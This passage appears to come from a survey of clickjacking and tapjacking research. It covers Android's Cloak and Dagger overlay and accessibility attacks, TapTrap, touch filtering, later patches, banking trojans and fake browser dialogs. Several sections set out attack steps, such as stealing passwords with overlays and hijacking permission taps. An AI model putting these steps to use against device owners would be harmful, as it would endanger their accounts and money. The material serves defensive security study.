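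A hidden delay of about half a second seems well worth adding. In the 2012 study, even 250 milliseconds prevented nearly all the accidental double-clicks, and the Firefox flaws are a good reason to allow extra time for animations and slow computers. Delays of several seconds are harder to justify for routine prompts, because they slow everyone down and do not stop a distracted or willing user. A second click in another place is better suited to rare decisions with serious consequences, such as giving an app lasting access to an email account.

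## Android overlays and the Cloak and Dagger attacks

An Android app with the right permission can draw over any other app on the phone, including Settings, where the owner decides what each app may do. *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) showed that if the same app can also use Android's accessibility service, it can take over the phone without the owner noticing.

### Two permissions with ordinary uses

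The first permission lets an app draw overlays, windows that appear on top of other apps. The app chooses their shape, contents, position and transparency, and whether they catch taps or let them through to whatever is underneath. Facebook Messenger used the permission for floating chat bubbles, and the password manager LastPass used it to offer a saved login over another app's login form. Fratantonio and colleagues found that 454 of the 4,455 top apps in Google's Play Store requested it, although Google's documentation advised that very few apps should.

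The second permission gives an app access to the accessibility service, which exists to help people with disabilities. A screen reader must know what is on the screen to read it aloud, and a voice-control app must press buttons for someone who can't. Android therefore notifies an app with this access whenever the user taps something or a new window opens. The app can also read the text of most controls and press them itself.

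Only 24 of the top apps used the accessibility service, and 17 of those also requested the overlay permission. None of the 24 was designed purely for people with disabilities. Most were security tools, such as password managers and antivirus apps.

Users had to turn on accessibility access in Settings and then accept a warning. An app could get the overlay permission much more easily. Android normally required users to grant it in a separate menu, but the Play Store granted it automatically to the apps it installed. Android also no longer listed a newer app's permissions at installation, so users might never learn that the app could draw over others. Fratantonio and colleagues believed that Google had deliberately made the grant automatic to spare users of very popular apps another prompt.

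### Control of the feedback loop

People usually notice when a phone does something they didn't ask for, because they press a button, look at the result and go back if it is wrong. Fratantonio and colleagues call this cycle the UI feedback loop. To control it, an app must be able to change what the user sees, find out what is really on the screen and what the user has pressed or typed, and send its own input.

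Either permission alone leaves a gap. An app that can only draw overlays can put a fake login form over Facebook's real one, but the user may grow suspicious when pressing "Log in" doesn't log them in. An app with only accessibility access can press "Install" on an unwanted program, but the user can watch it happen. An app with both permissions can steal a password and still give the user the result they expect:

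1. The accessibility service notifies the app that the user has opened Facebook's login screen.
2. The app draws copies of the password box and login button exactly over the real ones.
3. The user types the password into the copy and presses the copied button.
4. The app enters the password in the real box, presses the real button and removes its overlays.

The user is now logged in to their own account, and the attacker has the password. The app can confirm that the password is correct by checking whether the login succeeded.

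### Getting accessibility access with three taps

An attacker could start with an app that had only the overlay permission and trick the user into granting the accessibility permission. The user had to tap three things in Settings: the app's entry in a list, a switch and the "OK" button on the warning.

Android made such a sequence hard to hijack. An overlay could catch a tap or let it through, but not both. If it caught the tap, its app received the exact position. If the tap went through to another app, the overlay's app could detect that a tap had occurred, but Android replaced the position with zeros. An attacker who covered Settings with a false screen therefore couldn't tell whether the user had hit the hidden button, and didn't know when to show the next screen.

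Fratantonio and colleagues covered the whole screen with overlays that caught taps, except for one gap over the button they wanted the user to press. Android reported the real position of a tap that landed on an overlay but reported zeros for a tap that went through the gap, so the attacking app could tell when the user had pressed the button. It could then change its false screen at the right moment, as a legitimate app would. The three taps did not have to be consecutive or close together.

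After another researcher demonstrated an attack that covered the warning, Google made Settings reject the last tap, on "OK", if it had passed through another app's window. Fratantonio and colleagues got around this by covering everything except the button. The user saw Android's real "OK" button surrounded by the attacker's text, as with the cropped payment form described earlier. A stricter rule requiring the whole button to be visible would therefore not have helped.

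### What the app could do next

Once it had accessibility access, the app no longer needed the user's taps. It could play a video in a full-screen overlay while it operated Settings underneath. Behind the video, it allowed installation from outside the Play Store, installed a second app bundled inside it, and switched on all of that app's permissions. These included device administrator rights, which disabled the second app's uninstall button. The first app could then install a genuine game from the Play Store and delete itself, so the user would believe they had been playing the real game all along.

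Settings was a confused deputy in this attack, because it granted permissions in response to the malicious app's presses as if the owner had made them. The check for covered taps did not help, because Android did not apply it to presses made through the accessibility service.

Other attacks needed only one of the two permissions:

| What the attacker obtained | Permission needed | How the attack worked |
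|---|---|---|
| Everything the user typed | Overlay | The app put a transparent overlay on each key, in a known stacking order. A tap on one overlay made Android mark it as covering those lower in the stack, and the pattern of marks identified the key. |
| Everything the user typed | Accessibility | Android withheld the contents of password boxes but treated the on-screen keyboard as an ordinary app, so it reported each key press. |
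| The PIN that unlocks the phone | Accessibility | Android reported which number buttons the user pressed on the lock screen. The app could later enter the PIN and use the phone with the screen off. |
| One-time login codes | Accessibility | The app read the codes from notifications or from the screen of Google's Authenticator app. |

The researchers tested all of these attacks on a Nexus 5 running Android 6.0.1. The unlocking attack failed on phones that used a drawn pattern instead of a PIN, because they knew of no way to make the accessibility service imitate a swipe.

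### What 20 participants noticed

Fratantonio and colleagues recruited 20 people at their research institution, including doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and administrative staff. Participants needed only a little familiarity with Android. The researchers told them the study was about whether a new security mechanism had noticeable effects.

Each participant did two tasks on a phone the researchers provided. They did each task once with the attack and once without it, in random order.

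The first task was a short tutorial with buttons labelled "Start Tutorial", "Next" and "OK", followed by an animation of about 20 seconds. During the attack, tapping the three buttons turned on accessibility access. While the animation played, the app installed a second app called "Google Parental Control" and gave it every permission. The second task was to log in to Facebook with a test account, and the app stole the password.

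No participant suspected an attack in either task. A few reported differences between the two animations, such as length or sound quality, but these did not correspond to which run contained the attack. One participant thought the animation was shorter during the attack, and another thought it was longer.

In the Facebook task, 18 people noticed no difference. The other two saw visual glitches caused by faults in the prototype, one after tapping the username box and the other after pressing Enter instead of the login button. One of them attributed the glitch to the phone's touch sensitivity. The researchers then explained the attack to both and had them repeat the task, but neither could tell which run contained it.

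At the end, the researchers told participants that the first app was malicious and let them examine the phone, but nobody worked out what had happened. One person found "Google Parental Control" in the list of device administrators but assumed it belonged to the system. Another noticed that the phone now allowed installation from outside the Play Store. Of the 20 participants, two knew what the overlay permission did and five could describe the accessibility service, but nobody knew about both.

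These results are good evidence that the attacks are hard to notice, because the participants were looking for differences and had a clean run to compare, which real victims would not have. But the sample was only 20 people. Even if one user in seven could detect the attack, a sample that size would include no such user about one time in twenty. The study also does not estimate how many people would install such an app or make the three taps, because the researchers had already installed it and asked participants to follow the tutorial.

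### Google's response

The researchers reported the first problems to Google in August 2016. In their talk *Cloak & Dagger* at the Black Hat security conference, Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues (2017) described how Google's response to the accessibility attacks kept changing. In September Google declined to fix them because the service was working as intended. In October it rated them high severity, and in November it declined again, saying that limiting the service would make devices unusable. The following May it promised to update the documentation, and it later removed a note assuring developers that accessibility events would not contain passwords.

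Google could not easily restrict accessibility apps, because blind people need a screen reader to speak the keys on the keyboard and lock screen. Fratantonio and colleagues proposed that developers mark sensitive controls. Android would then block overlays above those controls and stop accessibility apps from pressing them or learning about taps on them. They acknowledged that this could interfere with some legitimate uses, and suggested an exception for accessibility apps approved as part of the system.

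Google's bug bounty programme generally excluded tapjacking. Its app review was also weak. The researchers submitted an app that requested both permissions and could download and run arbitrary code, and Google approved it for the Play Store within a few hours.

After the paper attracted press coverage, Google updated Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, to detect and block such apps, and said the next version of Android would have stronger protections. In July 2017 the researchers reported that all their attacks still worked on Android 7.1.2, then the current version. Test releases of the next version had fixed the attack that placed an invisible grid over the keyboard and, apparently, the one that hijacked taps to gain accessibility access. Google later fixed the other keyboard attack in its own keyboard app, according to *How Android's UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility*,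 a page from the German university FAU.

Looking for apps with both permissions was not a reliable way to find attackers, because the first app needed only the overlay permission if it tricked the user into installing a second one that used the accessibility service. On Android 6.0.1, the first app needed no permission if it used a "toast", a brief message that apps may normally show over others, but it then had to hijack two more taps. Inspired by the paper, Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also described an overlay attack that required no permission.

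By March 2019, Android could hide other apps' overlays while a sensitive screen was open. Fratantonio (2019), in *Betrayed by the Android UI*, judged this enough to prevent clickjacking, but only system apps could use it. Gmail, Signal, WhatsApp and many others remained exposed. Twitter decided not to act because of the effect on users, Signal said it had no effective remedy, and Facebook called the problem an accepted risk.

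Android 9 introduced Protected Confirmation, in which a secure part of the phone's processor draws the dialog and signs a record of the message the user approved. A bank's server can check that record before it sends any money. Fratantonio saw no way to clickjack such a dialog.

### How the permissions have changed

Android 10 removed the easiest starting point for Cloak and Dagger, which was the automatic overlay permission for apps from the Play Store. Users now had to grant it themselves, according to Android Police's *Android Q steps up the fight against overlay-based malware* (2019). A test version also revoked the permission after 30 seconds for apps installed from outside the store, but overlays already running stayed on the screen.

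Google said in 2019 that it would eventually remove the overlay permission, as reported in Android Police's *Google will entirely kill the overlay permission in a future Android release* (2019). Instead, it kept the permission and made it harder to grant. Since Android 11, an app can no longer send users straight to its own overlay switch, so they have to find the app in a general list. Google explains on its Android Developers site that the change is meant to make the grant "more intentional". Apps that screen calls or record the screen can still get the permission automatically.

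Google next concentrated on apps from outside app stores. Android 13 made it harder to give accessibility access to an app downloaded through a browser, messaging app or file manager, and Android 15 extended the restriction to overlays, text messages and device administrator rights. Android Authority's *Android 15 cracks down on sideloaded apps even harder to protect users* (2024) notes that the restriction does not apply to apps installed through the method designed for app stores, and that users can lift it for any app. A scammer can therefore try to talk a user through lifting it.

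Android 16 addressed one version of that scam by preventing users from granting accessibility access during a phone call with someone not in their contacts (Kleidermacher, 2025, *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025*). The restriction does not apply when a malicious app displays the instructions on screen without a phone call.

The strongest restriction so far came with Android 17. According to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), Advanced Protection, an optional security mode, now removes accessibility access from every app not labelled as an accessibility tool. Android Authority tested this in *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility* with an app that displays floating pop-ups, and could use the app only after turning the whole mode off. People who depend on automation tools or alternative home screens may therefore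 leave the mode off, and most people at risk from banking malware will probably never turn it on.

Google also announced warnings for apps that use accessibility access to keep imperceptible content on the screen. An app with that access can display overlays without the overlay permission, so restrictions on the overlay permission do little once the user has granted accessibility access.

### Overlays in banking malware

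Criminals mostly use overlays to imitate a bank's login screen. The victim knows they are entering a PIN but gives it to the wrong app. In the Cloak and Dagger attack on Settings, the victim presses a real button without knowing what it does. These attacks need different defences, because guarding the bank's real buttons against covered taps does not protect someone typing into a fake form.

RemControl is a current example, a trojan that the security company Group-IB has traced back to July 2026. Coker (2026) reports in *RemControl Banking Trojan Gives Attackers Remote Control of Android* that it has targeted customers of more than 30 banks in six countries. Victims download it from fake Play Store pages for a television app. It requests accessibility access on installation, then covers the real banking app with a full-screen form for PINs and card details. It also gives its operator a map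 of every visible control on the phone and blocks attempts to remove it. Its developer appears to have used an AI assistant to write much of the fake screens.

Another trojan hides real permission changes much as Cloak and Dagger does. On 26 November 2026, Taiwanese police described a fake app for watching short dramas. The app displays a false "Google Play update" and installs a trojan that has no icon and keeps showing instructions for turning on accessibility access. If the user follows them, the trojan covers the screen and gives itself 12 kinds of permission within tens of seconds, according to *裝「假黃果短劇App」中招！上百人網銀遭盜轉千萬* (張, 2026). Criminals can then operate the victim's banking app remotely at night.

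This closely resembles the step in which the researchers' app played a video while it changed permissions underneath. The first step is different because the trojan openly asks for accessibility access. Its persistent instructions were enough to get the user to turn it on, so the criminals did not need to hijack taps in Settings.

Police received more than 100 reports of stolen bank transfers between September and 21 November, with losses of over NT$17.42 million. They found the fake app on only some of the victims' phones, according to *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026), so the trojan may not account for the whole sum.

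The same article reports that in February 2024, retail banks in Hong Kong began restricting their apps on phones with suspicious software. By that October, they had reported no new cases of malware manipulating their apps, compared with more than 30 in 2023. This is encouraging, although it covers only about eight months and other changes may have contributed.

Banking apps commonly check for malicious accessibility services and warn the user or refuse to run if they find one. *Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps* (2026) explains how malware called FjordPhantom defeats this check by running the genuine banking app inside a virtual environment that the malware controls. The malware can then interfere with the check while the app runs, without changing the app's code, so the app's defences against tampering do not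 detect it.

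## Obscured-touch filtering and tapjacking without overlays

A banking or messaging app cannot remove malicious overlays from a phone, but it can discard taps that pass through them, because Android marks those taps. This mechanism, called obscured-touch filtering, works only if another window covers the relevant part of the screen. TapTrap, a newer attack, evades the filter without covering anything.

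### The two flags

When a user taps the screen, Android chooses the window that should receive the tap and checks whether other visible windows lie above it. It can then attach one of two flags to the tap. The obscured flag means the tap passed through another window. The partially obscured flag means another window covers part of the receiving window, but not the point touched.

Android's documentation used to suggest that the partially obscured flag also applied to taps that passed through an overlay. A correction in the code published by e Foundation, which makes a version of Android without Google's apps, clarifies that it does not. An app that checks only for that flag would therefore accept a tap on a button that an overlay covers completely, so a careful app has to check for the obscured flag as well.

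Developers can read the flags in their own code or turn on touch filtering for a particular button or area of the screen. With filtering on, Android discards every tap there that carries the obscured flag, so pressing "Pay" through an overlay does nothing. Severson (2020), in *Don't allow tapjacking permisisoncontroller*, turned on filtering throughout the part of Android that displays permission requests.

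Other apps have to enable filtering themselves, because it is off by default. *Scan-and-Pay on Android is Dangerous* (2019), which describes an attack that diverts payments to a criminal's wallet, says that filtering is useless against an overlay that catches the tap itself. The real button never receives the tap, so Android has nothing to discard.

### A covered question above an uncovered button

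Suppose a messaging app asks whether to share the user's location. The phone's screen is 2400 pixels tall, and the dialog's window spans rows 800 to 1600, counting from the top. A malicious game covers everything down to row 1380 with an overlay.

| Part of the dialog | Rows | What the app drew | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 900–1300 | "Share your location with this contact for 30 days?" | "New high score! Tell your friends?" |
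| Button | 1400–1520 | "Share" | The same "Share" button, uncovered |

The user taps "Share" at row 1460. Android sets the obscured flag on a tap if the overlay covers the point touched. Here the overlay ends 80 pixels above that point, so Android doesn't set the flag and touch filtering lets the tap through. The messaging app starts sharing the user's location.

The partially obscured flag depends on the whole window. The overlay covers rows 800 to 1380 of the dialog, so Android does attach that flag. The outcome changes with the position of the overlay:

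| What the overlay covers | Flag on the tap | Touch filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the dialog's window | None | Accepts the tap |
| The question | Partially obscured | Accepts the tap |
| The button | Obscured | Discards the tap |
| The question and the button | Obscured | Discards the tap |

According to the note accompanying Google's *Add new MotionEvent flag for partially obscured windows*, the obscured flag had come to depend only on whether the tapped point was covered, which left dialogs open to attacks that covered their text. Google's engineers added the partially obscured flag as a workaround for Android's own dialogs and at first did not make it available to other developers. Google's *Class android.view.MotionEvent* lists the flag among the additions for Android 10.

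According to Google's guide to tapjacking, Android still has no default protection against partial covering, so developers have to write code that rejects taps made while a screen is partly covered. An attacker may not need an overlay to partly cover a screen. In what the guide calls an activity sandwich, a malicious app opens another app's screen and then puts one of its own on top. The guide advises developers not to let other apps open their screens unnecessarily.

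Rejecting every partially obscured tap can block legitimate taps. The flag does not distinguish a harmful overlay from a chat bubble over an empty corner of the dialog, so a user with a chat bubble there would find that "Share" had stopped working for no visible reason. Android Developers warned in 2025 that the check can interfere with harmless apps, so some developers cannot use it.

### Hiding overlays and blocking taps

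Since Android 12, any app, not just a system app, can have Android hide other apps' overlays while a sensitive screen is open. In the location example, the false high score would vanish and the user would see the real question. A chat bubble would vanish too, but the "Share" button would keep working. For a payment or permission screen that is open for a few seconds, hiding overlays is a better tradeoff than rejecting taps.

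Android 12 also introduced a defence that needs no work from developers. By default, the system blocks what it calls untrusted touches, which are taps that pass through another app's window on their way to the target. Google's *Behavior changes* and a copy of the developer documentation at e Foundation set out the exceptions:

| Window that the tap passes through | Does Android deliver the tap? |
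|---|---|
| A window belonging to the app that receives the tap | Yes |
| A trusted window, such as the keyboard, the assistant or an accessibility overlay | Yes |
| An invisible or completely transparent window | Yes |
| One app's overlays, if their combined opacity is at most 0.8 | Yes |
| Any other window | No |

The opacity limit presumably exists so that apps that tint or dim the screen can keep working. To combine several overlays, Android works out how much of the picture underneath they let through. An overlay with opacity *a* lets through 1 − *a*, so for overlays with opacities *a₁* to *aₙ* the combined opacity is

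*1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)*

Two overlays from the same app, each with an opacity of 0.5, let through a quarter of the picture. Their combined opacity is 0.75, and Android delivers the tap. A third such overlay raises the combined opacity to 0.875, and Android blocks the tap. This calculation stops one app from stacking many faint layers into a solid one. But Android calculates the combined opacity separately for each app, so two cooperating apps could each draw an overlay at 0.8 and together let through only 4 percent of the picture of the real dialog.

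The limit is loose even for a single overlay, because users can easily miss a dialog that shows through a bright game at one-fifth of its normal strength. Chrome's visibility tracking is far stricter. Blocking untrusted touches also does not protect the location dialog, because the tap never passes through the overlay.

Malicious apps have also used toast messages to draw over other apps without the overlay permission. Android 11 stopped newer apps from showing custom toasts from the background, so attackers queued many toasts while their app was still on the screen, and these kept appearing after the user left the app. According to Google's guide, Android 12 fully prevents this.

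### Limits on accessibility apps

Blocking untrusted touches does not stop apps with accessibility access, because their overlays count as trusted. Since Android 16, developers can mark part of a screen as sensitive. Android then prevents apps with accessibility access from reading or pressing anything there unless they have declared themselves accessibility tools.

Malware could make the same declaration. According to *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025), Google's Play Store will reject an app that makes it falsely, and Play Protect will block the app on users' phones. The protection therefore depends on Google distinguishing real screen readers from fake ones, which is still easier than working out the purpose of each button press.

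Android also applies the new protection automatically wherever a developer has already turned on touch filtering. Manuel and Clifford quote an engineer at Revolut, a financial app, who says the company built its own defence against accessibility malware and can now gradually retire it.

The design is close to what Fratantonio and colleagues proposed after Cloak and Dagger in 2017, including the exception for real accessibility apps. It stops malware from pressing the "Share" button, but if the game has covered the question and the user presses "Share", the messaging app still receives an ordinary tap. Google's guide therefore overstates the protection when it presents the design partly as a remedy for partial covering.

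### Comparing pictures on a phone

Strict rules about windows on Android break harmless apps, while lenient ones let attacks through. *ClickShield* (Possemato et al., 2018) describes a system that lets overlays cover a sensitive app and uses image analysis to check whether the result could confuse the user. The system should accept a chat bubble in an empty corner but not a false question placed over the real one.

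They tested a prototype on 104 harmless and malicious cases and reported that it detected every known attack with negligible delay. One attack came from real malware that appeared after they had finished the design, which is better evidence than detecting attacks they already had in mind. But they built the test set themselves, and attackers had no chance to adapt to the system.

ClickShield is the same kind of defence as those in browsers that compare a dialog with a clean copy. Google has instead continued to write rules about windows.

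### TapTrap

Android calls each screen of an app an activity. One app can open another app's activity, for example when a shopping app opens a payment app, and it can choose the animation that brings the new screen into view. Beer, Squarcina and colleagues (2025), in *TapTrap*, turned that choice into an attack that needs no permissions:

1. The user plays a game that involves tapping things on the screen.
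2. The game opens a sensitive screen, such as a request for the camera, and chooses a fade-in animation that keeps it almost completely transparent.
3. The new screen is now on top and receives the user's taps, but the user still sees the game.
4. The game draws its next target exactly where the "Allow" button is, and the user taps it.
5. The game brings itself back to the front before the other screen can become visible.

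This is the same arrangement as in the 2009 Twitter worm, with a transparent target in front of a visible decoy. The sensitive screen has no window above it, so Android attaches neither flag to the tap, and hiding overlays has no effect. Android doesn't block the tap as an untrusted touch because it doesn't pass through another app's window. The user never has to grant the overlay permission.

Beer and colleagues showed that a malicious app could use the method to get past Android's permission requests and to wipe the phone. It also worked against websites, which Android apps often show in Custom Tabs, browser screens that open inside the app. *Animation-based tapjacking on Custom Tabs*, Beer's report to Mozilla, describes an animation that would take 20 seconds to raise the page's opacity from zero to 0.0005, leaving the page practically invisible.

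The demonstration opened a website that asks for camera access. The malicious app showed two red buttons, one after the other. The first lay over a checkbox that makes Firefox remember the user's decision, and the second lay over "Allow". Firefox shares permissions between Custom Tabs and the main browser, so the website kept its camera access after the user left the app. Frame restrictions such as frame-ancestors did not help because the page was not in a frame.

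The attack has practical limits. Beer found that the app should bring itself back after about 2.5 seconds, so the user has to tap within that time, which is why games suit the attack well. Button positions also differ between phones, and Beer had adjusted the demonstration by hand for one model. In that demonstration, the user had already given Firefox permission to use the camera.

### How many apps and users it could fool

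Beer and colleagues analysed 99,705 apps from the Play Store and found that 76.3 percent, or about 76,000, had at least one screen vulnerable to the attack. The figure shows that developers rarely guarded against hostile animations, but it is a poor measure of the damage an attacker could do, because the vulnerable screen might be a help page. The permission dialogs built into Android were a more valuable target, and they were present on every phone.

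Beer and colleagues also searched the same apps for signs that anyone was already using the technique. Android is supposed to limit these animations to three seconds, but they found 61 that exceeded the limit. They also scored each animation on how suspicious it looked. Twenty-eight apps had at least one animation with a score of 50 or more, but none turned out to be exploiting TapTrap.

That is reassuring about the Play Store but weaker evidence about malware in general, because the survey did not cover the fake download pages through which the banking trojans described earlier reached their victims.

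TU Wien Informatics' *TapTrap!* (2025) tested whether people would notice the attack by having 20 participants play KillTheBugs, a game in which players score points by tapping small insects. The game secretly opened another app and placed the insects over the controls that the attack needed the player to press. The attack obtained several permissions this way, including camera access. All 20 participants failed to notice at least one version of it.

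"At least one" is a weaker result than it may sound, because it includes participants who spotted most of the versions. An attacker, though, needs only one version to go unnoticed. The study suggests that users can't depend on watching the screen carefully to protect themselves, which is unsurprising when what they must notice is almost perfectly transparent.

Android shows an icon in the status bar while an app uses the camera or microphone, and Beer recommends watching for it. The icon can reveal that an app is recording, but only after the app has the permission, and it doesn't help if an attack has already wiped the phone. Before the patch, users could protect themselves by turning off all animations in Android's accessibility settings.

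### Fourteen months to a patch

The researchers reported the problem in October 2024 to Google's Android team and to the makers of Firefox, Chrome, Brave and Edge. Beer suggested browsers ignore all touches until the opening animation has finished, which would protect them even if Android never changed.

A Mozilla developer wondered whether a high severity rating was too much for an attack that requires the victim to install a malicious app, but thought a moderate rating would understate it, and the rating stayed high. MITRE's *CVE-2025-1939*, published on 4 March 2025, records the fix in Firefox 136. Chrome's developers adopted the same rule about animations, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-3067* lists Chrome versions before 135.0.7049.52 as vulnerable. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, had fixed the problem for its own users by late July.

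Google's standard Android was still vulnerable when the researchers presented their paper that August. Two changes fixed it. *When an opaque window has alpha < 0.5* (Wu, 2025), dated 22 July, stopped Android from delivering touches to a supposedly opaque window whose opacity has dropped below one half. In September, *Cut max duration for default transition to 1500* (Wu, 2025) reduced the longest permitted animation from 3 seconds to 1.5. Wu called three seconds "way too long".

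Google released both changes on 1 December 2025, and OSV's *ASB-A-266433089* (2025) lists fixes for Android 13 to 16. Both changes cite a bug report with a much lower number than the one Google gave to TapTrap. If Google numbers its reports in order, someone reported the weakness before October 2024.

The browsers' fix is cleaner than Android's because a browser that waits for the animation to end doesn't have to check how transparent the page was or for how long. Android's fix protects every app at once, but it depends on the choice of two numbers. A shorter time limit makes the attack harder but still possible, and it helps only if Android enforces it better than the old limit.

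The opacity threshold is also inconsistent with the older rule for overlays. Android now accepts a tap on a transparent screen only if the screen is at least 50% opaque, but it accepts a tap through an overlay that is up to 80% opaque. The dialog is about as hard to see in both cases, but Android treats them differently because it has a separate rule for each technique.

### More tapjacking flaws in 2026

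Google's later updates fixed many more tapjacking flaws. The public descriptions are only a sentence or two long and mostly name the faulty code, so readers have to guess some details of the attacks.

Some of the flaws were in screens where a tap grants something valuable. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-48528* (2025) describes a way to draw over Android's biometric prompts, which ask for a fingerprint or a face. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-28572* (2026) reports that Google fixed a misleading display on the app installation screen in September 2026. Its *CVE-2026-28656* (2026) reports that Google also fixed an overlay problem that month on the screen that makes an app a device administrator.

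A third flaw that month could let an attacker bypass the user's consent when Android forwards a request between a personal and a work profile. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-28631* (2026) lists every version from Android 14 to Android 17, then the newest release, as affected.

Other flaws were in the code that tracks windows, on which all the rules about overlays depend. *Include color layers in input list to fix tapjacking vulnerability* (Yang, 2024) corrected one of them. Android had left plain layers of colour out of the list it uses to calculate what covers a window, so it could deliver a tap through a layer that was visible to the user but not included in the calculation.

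Similar problems followed in 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0007* (2026) reports that an attacker could trick someone into accepting a permission by exploiting a March flaw in the code that passes on window information. In June, OpenCVE's *Tapjacking Overlay Bypass Enables Local Privilege Escalation in Android Letterbox InputInterceptor* (2026) describes the same danger in the code for letterboxing, which puts bars around an app that does not fill the screen. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-28577* (2026) describes another June flaw in the function that adds windows to the screen.

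OSV's *ASB-A-405392600* (2026) records another tapjacking flaw involving animations, this one in the function that starts the split-screen animation. Google fixed it in June, six months after patching TapTrap.

These flaws are a small share of those Google fixes. The June update fixed 124 vulnerabilities (The Hacker News, 2026), and the one that attackers were known to be exploiting was an arithmetic error unrelated to tapjacking. The September figures add up to about 180 (SecurityWeek, 2026). The descriptions of the flaws are also unreliable about user interaction. Most say that an attack needs none, including the two that involve tricking a user into accepting a permission, which probably requires a tap.

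### Forbidding techniques or checking the display

Google has mostly responded to tapjacking by restricting one technique at a time: first overlays, then toasts, then bursts of toasts, and then long transparent animations. Each rule is easy to apply and easy for developers to understand, and it breaks only the apps that use the restricted technique. Wu's two changes to Android were small, and few legitimate apps need a three-second fade.

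The disadvantage of listing forbidden techniques is that Android offers many ways to change what is on the screen, and its developers keep adding more. TapTrap broke none of the rules about overlays, although the user could not see the dialog at all. Letterboxing and split-screen mode are ordinary features that someone found a way to misuse. A technique can be added to the list only after someone discovers it, and adding TapTrap took 14 months.

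The alternative is to check, at the moment of the tap, whether the dialog on the screen looks as it should. That one test would catch a solid overlay, a false question above a real button and a nearly transparent permission request. It would need no special rule for animations. It could tolerate a chat bubble in a corner if it used criteria like ClickShield's for what might confuse a person.

Checking the display would have the same weaknesses as the equivalent browser checks, including the time needed to read finished pixels and the need for a separate input delay. Designers would also have to decide how much tinting or dimming to allow. Calculating visibility from a list of windows is faster, but the check misses anything left off the list, as happened with the colour layers.

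Google could use different methods for different screens. Android itself draws the screens for granting permissions, installing apps and appointing device administrators, so Google knows exactly how they should look. These screens are few and rarely used, and a pause of a few hundredths of a second would bother nobody, so checking the finished picture seems well worthwhile. Google doesn't know how the millions of screens designed by other developers should look. For those, the main defence will probably remain rules about techniques, along with the browsers' simple precaution of ignoring taps until a screen has finished appearing.

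## Imitation prompts and clicks made by software

Most of the attacks described so far combine a real dialog with a real person's click. Two related attacks fake either the dialog or the click. An imitation prompt is a fake dialog drawn by an attacker, who receives whatever the user clicks or types there. A synthetic click is a click that software makes on a real dialog. Checking that the real dialog is fully visible does not stop either attack.

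### Drawing a browser inside a page

A website controls every pixel in its own part of the browser window, so it can imitate a security dialog, including buttons that change colour under the cursor. It can also draw a fake browser window that seems to float above the page, with its own address bar and padlock. Researchers call this a picture-in-picture attack. The address in the fake bar is ordinary text, so the attacker can write anything there.

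The browser itself draws the strip at the top of the window, which holds the real address bar. Eric Lawrence, who has worked on Microsoft's browsers, discusses the border between this strip and the page in *The Line of Death* (2017). The name comes from the idea that users can safely trust what is above the line but are in danger if they trust what is below it.

A page cannot draw across the border between its content and the browser's own interface, so browsers place some security dialogs where they overlap the border or at least hang from it, as Chromium's guidance recommends. Chrome's dialogs once had a small arrow that pointed up across the border. Some sites had begun to draw a copy of the arrow just below the border, and Lawrence expected this to fool most users. Chrome seems to have dropped the arrow by version 70.

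The border is also less clear than it sounds. The page chooses the title and icon that appear above the border, and a fraudster can register an address that resembles a bank's. A full-screen page hides everything above the border. Phones have so little screen space that, according to Lawrence, an app on almost any of them can imitate another app or the operating system. Chromium's research found that users do not understand the border well, and that a dialog's position matters less to them than its familiarity or cues such as logos and account names.

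### The picture-in-picture experiment

In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) tested whether people could recognise a fake browser window. Their 27 participants first logged in to the real PayPal and Bank of the West websites with accounts the researchers had made up. They then opened 12 links and judged whether each site was genuine or fraudulent.

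Three of the links led to a page that drew a fake Internet Explorer window. Participants could drag this window around the page, and clicking its padlock showed false certificate details. It also had a fake fraud filter that labeled the site as not suspicious.

The fake windows fooled 63 percent of participants, and only three people rejected all three fakes. Two of them became suspicious when a feature such as right-clicking did not work, and the other refused to trust any pop-up window. Two of the fakes had blue frames while the computer's real windows were silver, but the colour made no measurable difference. Most participants struggled to see the mismatch even after the researchers pointed it out.

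Professionals could miss such differences too. Lawrence recalls a visit from a large financial company whose information security department had passed around a screenshot of a picture-in-picture attack. Nobody there recognised the attack. Lawrence spotted it at once because the inner and outer windows came from different versions of Windows.

Participants who had read Microsoft's help pages about the browser's security features were more likely than the control group to accept the fake windows. The pages described the warnings that the browser showed on fraudulent sites, and several readers assumed that a site without a warning was safe.

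The sample was small, and browsers have changed a lot since. But the researchers had told participants to look for fraud, so people browsing normally would probably have done worse. Participants in a later eye-tracking study, *Why phishing still works* (Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson, 2015), received similar instructions and still detected only 53 percent of fraudulent websites.

### People who were not looking for fakes

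*Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem by hiding the purpose of the study. The researchers paid 504 people to review three online games. They secretly ran the third game's website, which claimed that players had to install software from Microsoft or Apple and then displayed a copy of the operating system's password prompt.

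In the most effective versions, over 20 percent of participants typed a password that they later admitted was real. The researchers did not collect passwords as participants typed them, but asked afterwards whether the password was genuine. If a participant said it was not, the researchers asked for permission to upload it, which gave anyone who had lied a good reason to confess.

People who refused to type a password had not always recognised the fake. Only 35.3 percent of them said they had thought the window might be trying to steal their password. Many of the others may not have wanted to install the software.

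A more recent test used people with much more technical knowledge. Kasenurm (2025), in *Web eID Authentication Window Spoofing Proof-of-Concept*, copied the window in which Estonians enter a PIN to log in to websites with their ID cards. The ten participants all had a background in computing, and several had studied cybersecurity. Each first examined the genuine window and explained what a careful user should check, then logged in through it. After the site simulated a stall, the person running the study suggested reloading the page and trying again, which brought up the fake window.

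Eight of the ten entered their PIN. One had just seen the real window in Estonian and did not notice that the fake was in English. Two others entered it despite knowing a reliable test for a genuine window. One had said minutes earlier that a genuine window should be able to cross the browser's border, and the other had mentioned that it should have its own icon in the taskbar.

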